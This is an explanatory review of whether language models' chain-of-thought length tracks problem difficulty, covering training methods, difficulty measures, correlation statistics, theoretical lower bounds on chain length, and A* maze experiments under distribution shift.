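# Does chain-of-thought length track problem difficulty in language models when the test problems differ from the training problems?

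## Chains of thought, measures of difficulty, and distribution shift

A language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, based on the text so far, and adds one. Many models write out some working before giving a final answer to a problem. This working is the chain of thought, and its length is the number of tokens in it. Users first got chains of thought by prompting, with a line such as "Let's think step by step". Developers now train models to write long ones unprompted, usually by reinforcement learning, and models trained this way are called reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel and colleagues, 2025) credits OpenAI's o1 with first showing what such models could do. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January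 2025, was the first highly capable reasoning model whose chains anyone could read.

Chains of thought range from a few dozen tokens to tens of thousands. Each token requires another pass through the network, so a longer chain uses more computation. Many researchers also treat length as a sign of how hard the problem was. This inference needs justification, especially for problems unlike those in the training data, because the usual training methods do little to tie length to difficulty.

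### How models learn to write chains of thought

One method is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers show the model a problem with a written chain and an answer, and adjust the network so that each token of the example becomes more probable. The chains may come from people, from another model, or from a program that logs its own steps. Palod, Stechly and colleagues (2025) used a program in *Performative Thinking?*, training a small model on 500,000 mazes, each with the log of A*, a search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. A log like this, in a fixed formal format, is called a trace, and its length exactly matches the amount of work the algorithm did. The length of a chain in ordinary language isn't guaranteed to match the work a problem requires. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* that the people and models who write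 these chains rarely follow any rule about how much working a problem should get. The model learns whatever relation between problem and length the examples contain.

In reinforcement learning, the model is not given example chains of thought to imitate. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for R1-Zero, the forerunner of R1. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and a rule checked the final answers. Training made attempts that scored above the average for that question more probable and the others less probable. The model was rewarded for a correct answer and for putting the working and the answer inside the right tags, regardless of the working's content or length. The only explicit limit on length was a cap of 32,768 tokens, which the developers doubled late in training. R1 itself was trained in alternating rounds of imitation and reinforcement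 learning, including one round of imitation on about 800,000 examples.

Palod and colleagues write that imitation and reinforcement learning both put pressure only on the final output. This is nearly right for reinforcement learning with rewards of this kind, but too strong for imitation, which trains the model to reproduce every token of the example chain. A model that imitates A* therefore gets a lot of training on chain length, but only for mazes like the ones it saw.

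### Length as "thinking effort"

R1-Zero's chains grew longer throughout its training, while its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues describe the growth as an increase in "thinking time" and attribute it "solely" to the model's own adaptation. But they also report that length and accuracy both jumped when the cap on length doubled, which suggests that the cap also mattered. They then tested the finished R1 on problems from 2024 mathematics competitions. It averaged 8,793 tokens per problem, with fewer than 7,000 on the simple ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. They concluded that R1 allocates computation according to a problem's complexity, though they concede that it sometimes uses too much on simple questions. They measured difficulty by R1's own success rate on a single attempt, so the result shows that R1 wrote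 more on problems it failed more often, but not that those problems needed more computation.

This interpretation has still spread. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a textbook, repeats the account of a model that learns to allocate more thinking time. *DyCon* (2026), which presents a method for controlling reasoning while a model runs, uses the remaining length of the chain of thought as a proxy for difficulty, on the grounds that length reflects the computation a model allocates to a problem.

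Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that models answer better when they write intermediate tokens first, but object to calling those tokens "thinking" and to treating their number as effort. They attribute the growth in R1-Zero's responses to the training formula, which spreads the final reward evenly over all the tokens of an attempt and so favours longer attempts whether or not the reasoning improves. Growth is not universal either, since *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports shrinking responses in two other models under reinforcement learning. Kambhampati and colleagues also cite their group's maze experiments, in which trace length tracked A* on familiar kinds of maze but not on others. As a speculative alternative, they suggest that a chain of thought works like a learned addition to the prompt, a string of tokens that makes a correct answer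 more likely. Such a string could be long or short for reasons unrelated to the problem.

Most of the evidence on length in *Position* comes from small models trained only on mazes, so it cannot establish how R1 behaves. The objection to R1-Zero's growth curve is stronger, and it holds even if the proposed explanation is wrong. The curve compares the same model at different stages of training, so it doesn't show whether the model at any given stage writes more for hard problems than for easy ones.

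### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The weakest claim is that, across different problems, harder ones get longer chains on average, whatever the size of the difference. R1's competition results support this for one kind of mathematics. Among repeated attempts at the same problem, however, longer chains can be less accurate. Marjanović and colleagues found that each problem has a range of lengths at which R1 does best, and that accuracy drops beyond it. An unusually long chain may therefore be a sign that the attempt is going wrong.

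A stronger claim is that length is proportional to the computation a problem requires. Zhang and colleagues give it a formal statement, their "compute law". Write κ(x) for the smallest number of elementary steps in any valid solution of problem x, and C(x) for the average number of tokens the model writes on it. The law is

C(x) = α·κ(x) + o(κ(x)),

where α is a constant for the model and the last term is overhead that becomes negligible as problems grow. They put it forward as a hypothesis about an optimal model, so a real model's failure to obey it counts against the model and leaves the hypothesis standing. Two consequences are testable. A problem that needs more steps should get at least as many tokens, and two unrelated problems posed together should get about the sum of what each gets alone. Most of the ten reasoning models they tested did reasonably well on the ordering and badly on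 the sums. R1, for instance, wrote about 300 more tokens on a squaring question than on a question that asked for a sum and then its square, and it was less accurate on the squaring question. Length can rise with difficulty, then, without measuring the computation required.

Chain length may overstate how much computation the model relied on, because a model might have its answer after three lines and go on writing for thirty. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers altered the written chain and recorded the effect on the answer. Models mostly still got easy questions right, but on hard ones they followed the altered chain into error. If that pattern is general, length reveals least about the source of an answer on easy problems, where the model can do without the chain. Even on hard problems, these experiments show only that the chain constrains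 the answer. Other methods are needed to find out whether it reflects the computation inside the network.

### What "difficult" can mean

Each of these claims needs a measure of difficulty that does not itself depend on length, and researchers use several.

Reference cost is the number of steps a stated algorithm takes to solve the problem. Palod and colleagues count the operations of A*. In one of their examples, the goal lies three cells from the start in one direction and one in the other, on an open grid with no walls between them. A* reaches the goal in 25 operations, listing 17 candidate cells and closing 8, counting the start. The count depends on the algorithm as well as the problem. Breadth-first search, which ignores the goal's location, would close at least 26 cells on the same grid.

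The length of the shortest possible solution is a different quantity. In that example it is four moves, which doesn't measure the work of finding them. Zhang and colleagues' κ is this kind of measure. They note that computing it is generally intractable, because proving that no shorter solution exists can mean searching an exponential number of candidates. They avoid the problem by building series of questions that repeat the same operation from one to thirty times. This fixes the order of difficulty but not the amount of difficulty in each question.

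Empirical difficulty is how often a given model, or a group of people, fails. It is popular because anyone can measure it on any problem that has a checkable answer. But it depends on the solver as well as the problem. Tuck and Verma (2025), in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared models with 10,000 human players on each of 58 *New York Times* Spelling Bee puzzles, in which players make words from seven letters. The models' and players' difficulty rankings of the words agreed only modestly. Between 83% and 91% of people found "data", "loll" and "acai", while the models missed them 94% to 98% of the time. Models sometimes solve problems that people fail. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 items that all three human judgments had got wrong. Empirical difficulty also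 doesn't show whether a model failed because a problem needs many steps or because its training included nothing similar, which matters when test problems differ from training problems.

Finally, human response time is how long people take to answer. It can differ even from human failure rates. People usually get long multiplication right but take a long time over it, and they may answer a trick question quickly and get it wrong.

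The length of a puzzle's shortest solution and a model's failure rate can rank puzzles in opposite orders of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks take 31. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom, and three pairs need only 11 moves. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the 31-move Hanoi puzzle almost every time but failed the 11-move crossing. River Crossing offers more choices at each move, but Shojaee and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap at such small sizes. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so they rarely appeared in the model's training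 data. They conclude that it is hard to tell which of two puzzles is harder for a model without knowing what it was trained on, and they mostly compare different sizes of the same puzzle.

### Distribution shift

Training problems come from some source, such as a web crawl, a question bank or a maze-drawing program. Test problems from the same source are in-distribution, even if the model never saw those particular problems. Test problems from another source are out-of-distribution, and the difference between the sources is a distribution shift. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, measure this shift with the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to any set of outcomes. It is 0 for identical sources and 1 for sources that never produce the same item. They prove that, with high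 probability, a model's expected error on the test source is at most its training error, plus 2B times the distance, where B is the largest possible error, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. The bound is loose, and it is uninformative once the distance reaches one half, because it then exceeds B. It applies only to error, so it doesn't predict the length of a chain of thought.

The effect of distribution shift on chain-of-thought length depends on what has shifted. The test problems may come from a different generator, which is the procedure that produces the problems. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) uses Wilson's algorithm to generate training mazes without loops, so only one route joins any two open cells. Some of its test mazes come from the Drunkard's Walk, which digs out cave-like spaces with loops and open chambers. The rules and notation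 stay the same. The test problems may also be larger, with more disks or more steps than any training problem had.

The wording or format of a prompt can change without changing the problem. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that adding a few hundred tokens of distracting text to the prompt cut Qwen3.5-27B's average reasoning length by 18%, and longer additions cut it by 50%. The added text changed neither the work the reference solution requires nor the shortest solution, so neither can explain the drop. Zhao and colleagues similarly divide shifts into task, length and format, although their "task" shifts go beyond a new generator to include operations the model has never been trained on.

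A new size range is the hardest of these to interpret because larger problems are both harder and less familiar. A new generator can also change difficulty and familiarity together, though to a lesser degree, if its mazes happen to need more or less search. Outsiders do not know the training data for most large models, so they have to guess what counts as a shift, as Shojaee and colleagues do with River Crossing.

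### Two correlation coefficients

Studies of length and difficulty usually condense the relation into a correlation coefficient. Pearson's r measures how closely paired values x and y follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x̄ and ȳ are the averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's ρ has the same range but depends only on order. It replaces each value by its rank and correlates the ranks, which, when there are no ties, comes to ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n the number of items.

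Suppose ten problems have reference lengths of 1,000, 2,000 and so on up to 10,000 tokens. A model matches the reference length on nine of them, but on the 9,000-token problem it produces a runaway trace, which never reaches an answer and stops only at the 32,000-token limit. With lengths in thousands of tokens, the numerator of r is 163 and the two sums of squares in the denominator are 82.5 and 719.6, so r is about 0.67. The runaway trace only swaps ranks with the 10,000-token problem, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is about 0.99.

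The effect of a runaway chain also depends on which problem produces it. If it is the easiest problem, that problem goes from having the shortest chain to having the longest, and every other problem drops one rank in length.

| The model's lengths | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All ten match the reference | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Runaway on the 9,000-token problem | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Runaway on the 1,000-token problem | −0.24 | 0.45 |

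Spearman's coefficient thus resists a single extreme value better than Pearson's, but it is not immune. The statistical paper *What can go wrong when observations are not independently and identically distributed* shows by simulation that many outliers distort both coefficients. Pearson's can also understate a perfectly monotonic but curved relation. *Evaluation of surrogate measures of insulin sensitivity* gives an example in which y always rises with x, yet Pearson's r is only 0.78.

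Neither coefficient measures whether the generated and reference lengths are equal. A model that wrote three times the reference length on every problem would score 1 on both. Palod and colleagues judge their plots partly by how close the points lie to the line where the two lengths are equal, which is a stricter standard than correlation.

The correlation also depends on the range of difficulty in the test set. Suppose the model's length is the reference length plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1,000 tokens. For ten problems with reference lengths spaced evenly from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, r is about 0.94. If they are spaced evenly from 5,000 to 6,000 instead, r falls to about 0.30, because the errors are now large relative to the differences between problems. ρ falls for the same reason. The correlation can therefore be lower on mazes from a new generator just because their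 reference lengths are closer together, even if the model's lengths are as accurate as before.

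## Theory: how long a chain of thought needs to be

Most language models are transformers, which produce each token by running once through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position in the text can draw on earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a single run as a shallow circuit. A longer input makes the circuit wider, because each layer handles more positions at once, but not deeper, because the number of layers stays the same. This limits the model on problems where each step needs the result of the step before. Writing tokens gets around the limit because each token becomes input to a new run, so a chain of T tokens gives the model T runs in sequence.

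Researchers trained small transformers on problems like finding the final order of five cards after a list of n instructions for rearranging them. A chain that records the order after every instruction solves these problems, and models that learned to write it succeeded at every input length tested, from 8 to 128. Models without a chain solved only the shorter inputs, though adding layers let them solve longer ones. Of the chain lengths the researchers tested, only one step per instruction solved the problem.

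### What additional steps make possible

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of tokens it may write before answering. They compared it with a Turing machine, the standard formal model of a computer, which reads and writes one symbol at a time. Write n for the length of the input, t(n) for the number of steps allowed, and CoT(t(n)) for the set of problems some transformer can solve in that many steps. Then

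TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²),

ignoring logarithmic factors on the right. The left half means that one token per machine step is always enough. The right half limits how much machine time a chain can replace. The square appears because each new token can attend to all the earlier ones.

| Steps allowed | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰: problems for circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size | Cannot simulate every finite automaton* |
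| About log n | At most L: problems that need only logarithmic memory | Cannot decide whether a directed graph connects two nodes* |
| Proportional to n | All regular languages, and at most the context-sensitive ones | Can simulate any finite automaton |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly P: problems solvable in polynomial time | Can solve systems of linear equations |

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input once, so it can track the five cards. The starred entries depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe, such as that TC⁰ is smaller than the next class up. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) still lists strong lower bounds against TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem. The positive results also assume a slightly generalised version of the normalisation step in standard transformers.

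The table leaves a wide gap between linear and polynomial chains. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, showed that longer chains let transformers solve more problems throughout that gap. For any reasonable t(n) that is at least n, and any ε > 0, some problem is solvable with about t(n)^(1+ε) steps but not with t(n). The classical theorem that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time, combined with the two inclusions above, separates t(n) only from t(n) raised to a power greater than 2. Le and colleagues obtained the finer result by padding inputs with dummy symbols. Their proof shows that such problems exist but doesn't identify a familiar one, and it doesn't cover chains shorter than the input.

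### A proved minimum for parity

Proving that a problem needs a long chain requires ruling out every shorter one. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, did this for parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. The obvious method is to write the parity so far after each bit, which takes N tokens for N bits. For 10110, the chain is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the final 1 means odd. They proved that no chain that solves parity can be shorter than a constant fraction of N, at least for transformers with hard attention, in which each attention head reads from exactly one position.

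The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the chain is so short that its length becomes negligible compared with N.

1. Fix the values of some of the input bits, chosen so that the attention heads lock onto them. Each value inside the network then depends on at most c of the bits that are still free, where c doesn't grow with N.
2. Each token of the chain now depends on only a few free bits. Fix those as well, which uses up at most c·H·L bits per token for a network with H heads and L layers.
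3. Because the chain has so few tokens, many input bits are still free. Yet the chain and the answer can no longer change.
4. Flipping any one free bit changes the parity, so the answer must be wrong for some string.

The argument doesn't apply to the AND function, which outputs 1 only when every bit is 1. Setting any single bit to 0 makes the output 0, and one attention head can detect a 0 without any chain. A function can therefore depend on every bit without requiring a long chain.

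Amiri and colleagues also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits while keeping only every k-th entry of the running parity. The models performed well until k reached about 3, so the chain could shrink to roughly a third of its full length. Replacing its entries with dots worked much worse, even with far more dots than input bits. In the hard-attention model, the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in N. Parity needs a minimum number of informative tokens, but a raw token count includes filler too.

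Two correct chains for the same multiplication problem can differ greatly in length. Amiri and colleagues proved that computing the middle digit of the product of two N-digit binary numbers needs a chain at least proportional to N. They also constructed a chain for the whole product whose length grows as N log N, while the length of the school method grows as N². Ignoring constant factors, multiplying two thousand-digit numbers takes about 10,000 tokens with their method and a million with the school method. A long chain on such a problem may therefore reflect the model's method more than the problem itself.

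These minimums also depend on the simplified model of a transformer being studied. *Reasoning About Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that limits how much information can pass from the earlier part of a text to the later part when the network produces a token. Parity needs no chain in this model, because one bit is enough to summarise the earlier part. Deciding whether ones outnumber zeros needs a chain proportional to the input length, because the count does not fit into a fixed number of bits. In Merrill and Sabharwal's model, however, an attention head that averages over all positions could read off the proportion of ones directly. In both models, deciding whether a path joins two nodes of a graph requires a chain that grows at least in proportion to the number of edges.

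Real transformers don't exactly match either idealisation. Some formal versions can compute parity without a chain of thought, but trained models rarely learn to do so on long strings. Amiri and colleagues attribute this to the fact that flipping any bit changes the answer, which makes suitable weights hard to find through training. A model may therefore need a chain of thought even if its architecture could in principle solve the problem without one.

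### Why a minimum does not predict the length

A lower bound describes the worst case at each input size for a whole family of problems. It can't rank two problems of the same size, such as two 100-bit strings, by how many tokens they need. It also sets no upper limit on length. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the number of tokens OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote rose roughly linearly with input size on their three problems, as the bounds suggest, but the models they tested often used far more than the minimum. Accuracy dropped substantially when the researchers capped the chain at too few tokens.

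Input size can be a poor guide to how long the chain needs to be. In pointer chasing, the input is a table in which each entry gives the position of the next entry to look up. Tomlinson and colleagues proved that the chain needs to grow with the number of look-ups, regardless of the table's size.

The bounds don't depend on the training data, so they still hold when the test problems differ from the training problems. If a model's chains on large, unfamiliar problems are shorter than the minimum for that family of problems, the model must get some of them wrong. Chains well above the minimum don't show that the model is right, since they may be correct, wasteful or nonsensical.

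### The compute law and its assumptions

The compute law of Zhang and colleagues, C(x) = α·κ(x) + o(κ(x)), is more ambitious, because it gives an expected length C(x) for each individual question. Their exact definition of complexity is

κ(x) = min{ℓ(τ) : v(x, τ) = 1}.

Here τ is a sequence of steps, each a single move of a fixed Turing machine, and ℓ(τ) is the number of steps. The verifier v returns 1 if τ is a valid solution to x.

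They derive the law from the two testable properties in the previous section, monotonicity and additivity. Monotonicity means that C(x₁) ≤ C(x₂) whenever κ(x₁) ≤ κ(x₂). Additivity means that two independent questions asked together take C(x₁) + C(x₂) tokens, apart from a small overhead. Questions count as independent if their combined complexity is the sum of their separate complexities.

The derivation is short if the overhead is zero. By monotonicity, questions of equal complexity get equal lengths, so length is some function f of complexity. Three independent questions of complexity 4 combine into a question of complexity 12, so f(12) = 3f(4). Two independent questions of complexity 6 also combine into a question of complexity 12, so f(12) = 2f(6). Therefore f(4)/4 = f(6)/6. The same reasoning works for any other pair of complexities, so the ratio of length to complexity is always the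 same constant, α.

This argument needs an unlimited supply of mutually independent questions at every level of complexity. In practice, Zhang and colleagues treat questions as independent if they draw on different mathematical concepts, which they admit is not rigorous, and a finite list of concepts would run out. Their extension to a small overhead also has a gap, because the law follows only if the overhead shrinks faster than they assume. If C(x) = κ log log κ, for example, the overhead of combining two questions becomes negligible relative to their total complexity, as they require, yet the number of tokens per step grows without limit.

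A larger problem is that an optimal transformer need not follow the law. A Turing machine has to read every bit of a string of a million ones to compute either its AND or its parity, so κ is at least a million for both. The hard-attention transformer needs no chain for AND and a long one for parity, so no single α fits both. The law counts serial machine steps, but a transformer does some of that work in parallel within a single run.

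The definition of κ also leaves out the search for a solution, such as the 25 operations A* needed to find the four-move route in the previous section's maze. If the solver must prove that no shorter route exists, κ includes some of this search. But if a valid solution is just a route, κ reflects the four moves, and changes elsewhere in the maze could add to the work of A* without changing κ. A model that has to search could then sensibly write much more for one maze than for another with the same κ. The questions Zhang and colleagues wrote to test monotonicity largely avoid this difficulty because they tell the model which operation to apply at each step.

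### Difficulty relative to what the model knows

Neither κ nor the cost of a stated algorithm depends on who is solving the problem. For example, long multiplication takes four single-digit products, plus some additions, for both 25 × 25 and 37 × 48. Someone who remembers that 25 squared is 625 can answer the first at once but still has to work out the second. Similarly, a model that saw 25 × 25 many times in training should write a shorter chain for it than for 37 × 48 if it writes no more than it needs, even though the reference cost is about the same.

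A familiar pattern, like a remembered answer, can let a model answer a question without carrying out the steps, so the number of steps no longer measures the work the model has to do. Zhang and colleagues excluded test questions whose answers followed a periodic pattern, such as 1 for every even number of steps and 0 for every odd number.

*AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) formalises this idea for an idealised solver that can find a solution to any task whose answers can be checked. The solver would eventually succeed without training data, but data can make it faster. The greatest possible speed-up can be exponential, and it depends on the algorithmic mutual information between the data and the solution, which is roughly how much having the data shortens a description of the solution. The theorem is about total solving time, not the number of tokens a transformer writes, so it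 supports the general argument but doesn't predict the length of any chain.

This may explain why length can correlate with reference cost on familiar problems but not on others. Suppose the harder problems in the training source are also rarer. Length may then rise with reference cost partly because familiarity falls. In a new source, a problem with a low reference cost may be as unfamiliar as one with a high cost, so an efficient model would have reason to write a lot on both. The correlation would weaken even though the model wrote nothing unnecessary, so a weak correlation is not in itself a fault.

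This argument has limits, because familiarity can't remove a lower bound on chain length that grows with input size. Memorization can help with common or small problems, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits, and no model can have stored the parity of each. The argument also needs a separate measure of familiarity, because without one it could explain any length after the fact. Accuracy helps narrow the possible explanations. A short chain with a correct answer is consistent with a memorized shortcut, while a runaway trace is a failure regardless of how familiar the problem was.

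The argument also assumes that the model is efficient, which ordinary training may not ensure. R1-Zero's reward, for instance, did not depend on length, apart from the cap. The assumption is weakest for a model trained only to imitate A*, because its target on every training maze was the full log, including the parts that a better-informed solver could have skipped. If its traces on new mazes are much shorter or longer than A*'s logs, it has departed from the procedure it was trained to reproduce, even when it finds a correct route.

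## Maze experiments: trace length when the test mazes come from another generator

In September 2025, Palod and colleagues trained a small transformer to write A*'s log for one kind of maze, tested it on other kinds, and plotted the length of each trace it wrote against the length of A*'s own log for the same maze. They published the scatter plots without correlation coefficients. In the May 2026 version of *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam and colleagues supplied coefficients, added a model trained on a second kind of maze, and counted how often each model found a route. Everyone who wrote the first paper also worked on the second, which used the same set-up, so the second isn't an independent replication.

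### A* on an open grid

A* keeps a list of cells found but not yet explored. For each cell, it records the number of moves from the start and an estimate of the moves left to the goal. These experiments use the Manhattan distance as the estimate, which adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal and ignores walls. A* repeatedly closes the cell with the lowest sum of the two numbers and adds its open neighbours to the list, until it closes the goal.

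Palod and colleagues print the full log for the open-grid example mentioned earlier, in which A* needs 25 operations to find a route of four moves. The start is at (18, 11) and the goal at (15, 12):

| Cell closed | Moves so far + estimate | Cells newly listed |
|---|---|---|
| (18, 11), the start | 0 + 4 | (17, 11), (19, 11), (18, 10), (18, 12) |
| (17, 11) | 1 + 3 | (16, 11), (17, 10), (17, 12) |
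| (18, 12) | 1 + 3 | (19, 12), (18, 13) |
| (16, 11) | 2 + 2 | (15, 11), (16, 10), (16, 12) |
| (17, 12) | 2 + 2 | (17, 13) |
| (15, 11) | 3 + 1 | (14, 11), (15, 10), (15, 12) |
| (16, 12) | 3 + 1 | (16, 13) |
| (15, 12), the goal | 4 + 0 | none |

The log has one entry for each closing and one for each newly listed cell. Each entry takes five tokens: "close" or "create", two coordinates, and the two numbers. The log's 25 entries therefore take 125 tokens. The plan that follows runs through (17, 11), (16, 11) and (15, 11) to the goal.

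A* also has to check for duplicates. The cells (18, 12) and (17, 12) are neighbours, but A* doesn't list (17, 12) when it closes (18, 12), because it had already listed (17, 12) from (17, 11). It needs this check wherever two routes meet. In a maze without loops, routes never meet, so the check only stops the search from going back the way it came.

All eight closed cells have a total of 4, so A* needs a rule for choosing among them. In this log, it closes tied cells in the order it listed them. If it had closed the tied cell with the lowest estimate first, it would have closed 5 cells and listed 13, for a total of 18 operations and 90 tokens. The reference trace length therefore depends on the tie-breaking rule as well as the algorithm.

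Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, shows that tie-breaking can greatly change how many cells A* closes. In one small grid with walls, two common rules that differ only in how they settle the last ties close 10 and 27 cells, and the ratio grows without limit in larger versions of the grid. Under any rule, A* must close every reachable cell whose total is below the length of the shortest route. In a winding maze, the Manhattan distance is usually far too low, so most of the cells A* closes fall in this group and the choice of rule matters little. On an open grid, A* only has to close the cells of a single shortest route, so the closed-cell count is least reliable as a reference there.

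A correct log also can't exceed 2,640 operations, or 13,200 tokens, because A* closes each of the 900 cells in a 30×30 grid at most once, and each of the 1,740 pairs of neighbouring cells can lead to at most one listing. The models in these experiments could write more than twice as many tokens. A runaway trace is longer than even the most thorough correct search, so it must contain errors.

### The model and the mazes

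Palod and colleagues used the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model, but trained it from random weights, without pretraining. They cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. Each training example listed the start, the goal and every wall cell of a 30×30 grid, followed by A*'s log and the route. Training on 500,000 mazes took 255,000 steps of eight examples each, or about four passes through the data. The model's text was limited to 32,000 tokens.

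All the training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which starts with a maze of one cell. It takes a random walk from a cell outside the maze, erasing any loops as they form, until the walk reaches the maze, and then adds the remaining path. It repeats this until the maze includes every cell. The result is a spanning tree, a network of passages that connects every cell without loops, and every possible spanning tree is equally likely.

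Two of the test generators also produce spanning trees, but they produce some trees more often than others. Kruskal's algorithm starts with all cells walled off from each other and goes through the walls in random order, removing each wall that separates two unconnected regions. Its mazes tend to have short connections and many dead ends. Randomised depth-first search digs a path until it has no unvisited neighbour to move to, backs up to the last cell that has one, and continues from there. Its mazes have long corridors and few branches.

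The Drunkard's Walk and Searchformer-style generators both allow loops. The Drunkard's Walk starts from solid wall and digs out every cell that a random walk passes through, until it has dug a set amount. Searchformer-style mazes are named after a model that Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained on A* logs in *Beyond A\**. Palod and colleagues later adopted the same log format. The maze generator turns between 30% and 50% of the cells into walls at random, chooses a start and a goal, and runs A*. It discards mazes that have no solution and those that are too easy, which Lehnert and colleagues defined as having a route shorter than the width of the grid.

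Palod and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 new mazes from each of these five generators. They also made 100 grids with no obstacles except four layers of wall around the edge, which leave an open square of 22 by 22 cells.

### Trace lengths on familiar and unfamiliar mazes

The model found a route on only 5 of the 100 open grids. Almost none of its traces were close in length to A*'s log, and many reached the 32,000-token limit. Some of the traces that reached the limit were for the easiest problems, where the start and goal were close together.

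The open grids, which Palod and colleagues describe as the simplest possible tasks, are simple for a person but not always for A*. With the tie-breaking rule in their example, A* closes every cell in the rectangle between start and goal. If the start and goal are at opposite corners of the grid, it closes all 484 cells and writes 4,835 tokens. With random positions it closes about 69 cells on average, so the correct trace is short for most of these grids. A different tie-breaking rule could shorten a correct trace but never lengthen it, because A* can't close a cell outside that rectangle under any rule. The open grids therefore show that a model can write a long trace even when the correct one is short, at least if it has never seen an open area.

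The coefficients that Valmeekam and colleagues report for mazes depend heavily on the generator. The second model in this table had the same architecture and was trained on the same number of mazes, but its training mazes were Searchformer-style.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | r | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | Wilson | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| Wilson | Searchformer-style | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Wilson | All five generators pooled | 0.008 | 0.413 |
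| Searchformer-style | All five generators pooled | 0.197 | 0.509 |

On new Wilson mazes, the model's traces rank almost exactly the same by length as A*'s logs. A few runaway traces would be enough to explain the much lower Pearson coefficient. For example, if 1% of the mazes, spread evenly over the range of difficulty, produced traces of 32,000 tokens and all the other traces matched A*'s logs in length, r would be 0.40 and ρ would be 0.98. This assumes that the logs average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,300, which is plausible for mazes of this size.

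Lehnert and colleagues had earlier found similarly close imitation. When they tested their models on the kind of maze used in training, most of the models reproduced A*'s log exactly on more than 90% of the mazes, although the logs ran to thousands of tokens. In those cases, the model's trace was necessarily the same length as A*'s log.

On Searchformer-style mazes, the Wilson-trained model's coefficients are indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.52 for r and 0.55 for ρ). Even if a random half of the traces were runaways and the rest still followed A*, ρ would be about 0.27. So this time, either nearly all the traces were runaways, or the lengths of those that ended were unrelated to how much searching A* would have done.

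The pooled coefficients are harder to interpret. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from them that there is "no real correlation" between the two lengths, but that fits only the Pearson coefficient of the Wilson-trained model. A ρ of 0.413 over 5,000 mazes is far from zero. That coefficient also combines mazes where the model follows A* closely with mazes where it doesn't follow A* at all, so it describes neither group. If more of the test mazes had come from Wilson's algorithm, the pooled coefficient would have been higher even with the same model.

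Neither paper gives separate coefficients for Kruskal, depth-first or Drunkard's Walk mazes, or for the mazes that a model solved. They also give none for the Searchformer-trained model on its own kind of maze, so it remains possible that imitation of A* is simply less exact on mazes with loops, even for a model trained on half a million of them.

### Recall and distance from the training data

Palod and colleagues attribute the match on Wilson mazes to "approximate recall rather than genuine problem-adaptive computation". More broadly, they propose that trace length depends on how far a problem is from the training data, not on how much computation it would take to solve from scratch. Valmeekam and colleagues also suggest that the match may be an artifact of the training distribution.

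Ordinary recall can't explain the match. The test mazes were new, and the training set covers a tiny fraction of the possible mazes. Even a five-by-five grid has 557,568,000 spanning trees, more than a thousand times the number of training mazes. A model also can't write thousands of tokens of valid search through an unfamiliar maze by remembering the trace of another maze, and nearly all the traces tested were valid. Valmeekam and colleagues used a program to check every operation, for instance that the model closes only cells it has already listed and never enters a wall. Among the Wilson mazes that the model solved, 97.7% of the traces passed. On Kruskal mazes, which come from a generator absent from training, 97.2% passed.

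A looser meaning of recall is more defensible. The model may have learned a procedure that agrees with A* on mazes without loops but fails on other mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that a network that has learned an algorithm should generalise as the algorithm does. A* handles loops without any change, so by that standard the model hasn't learned it.

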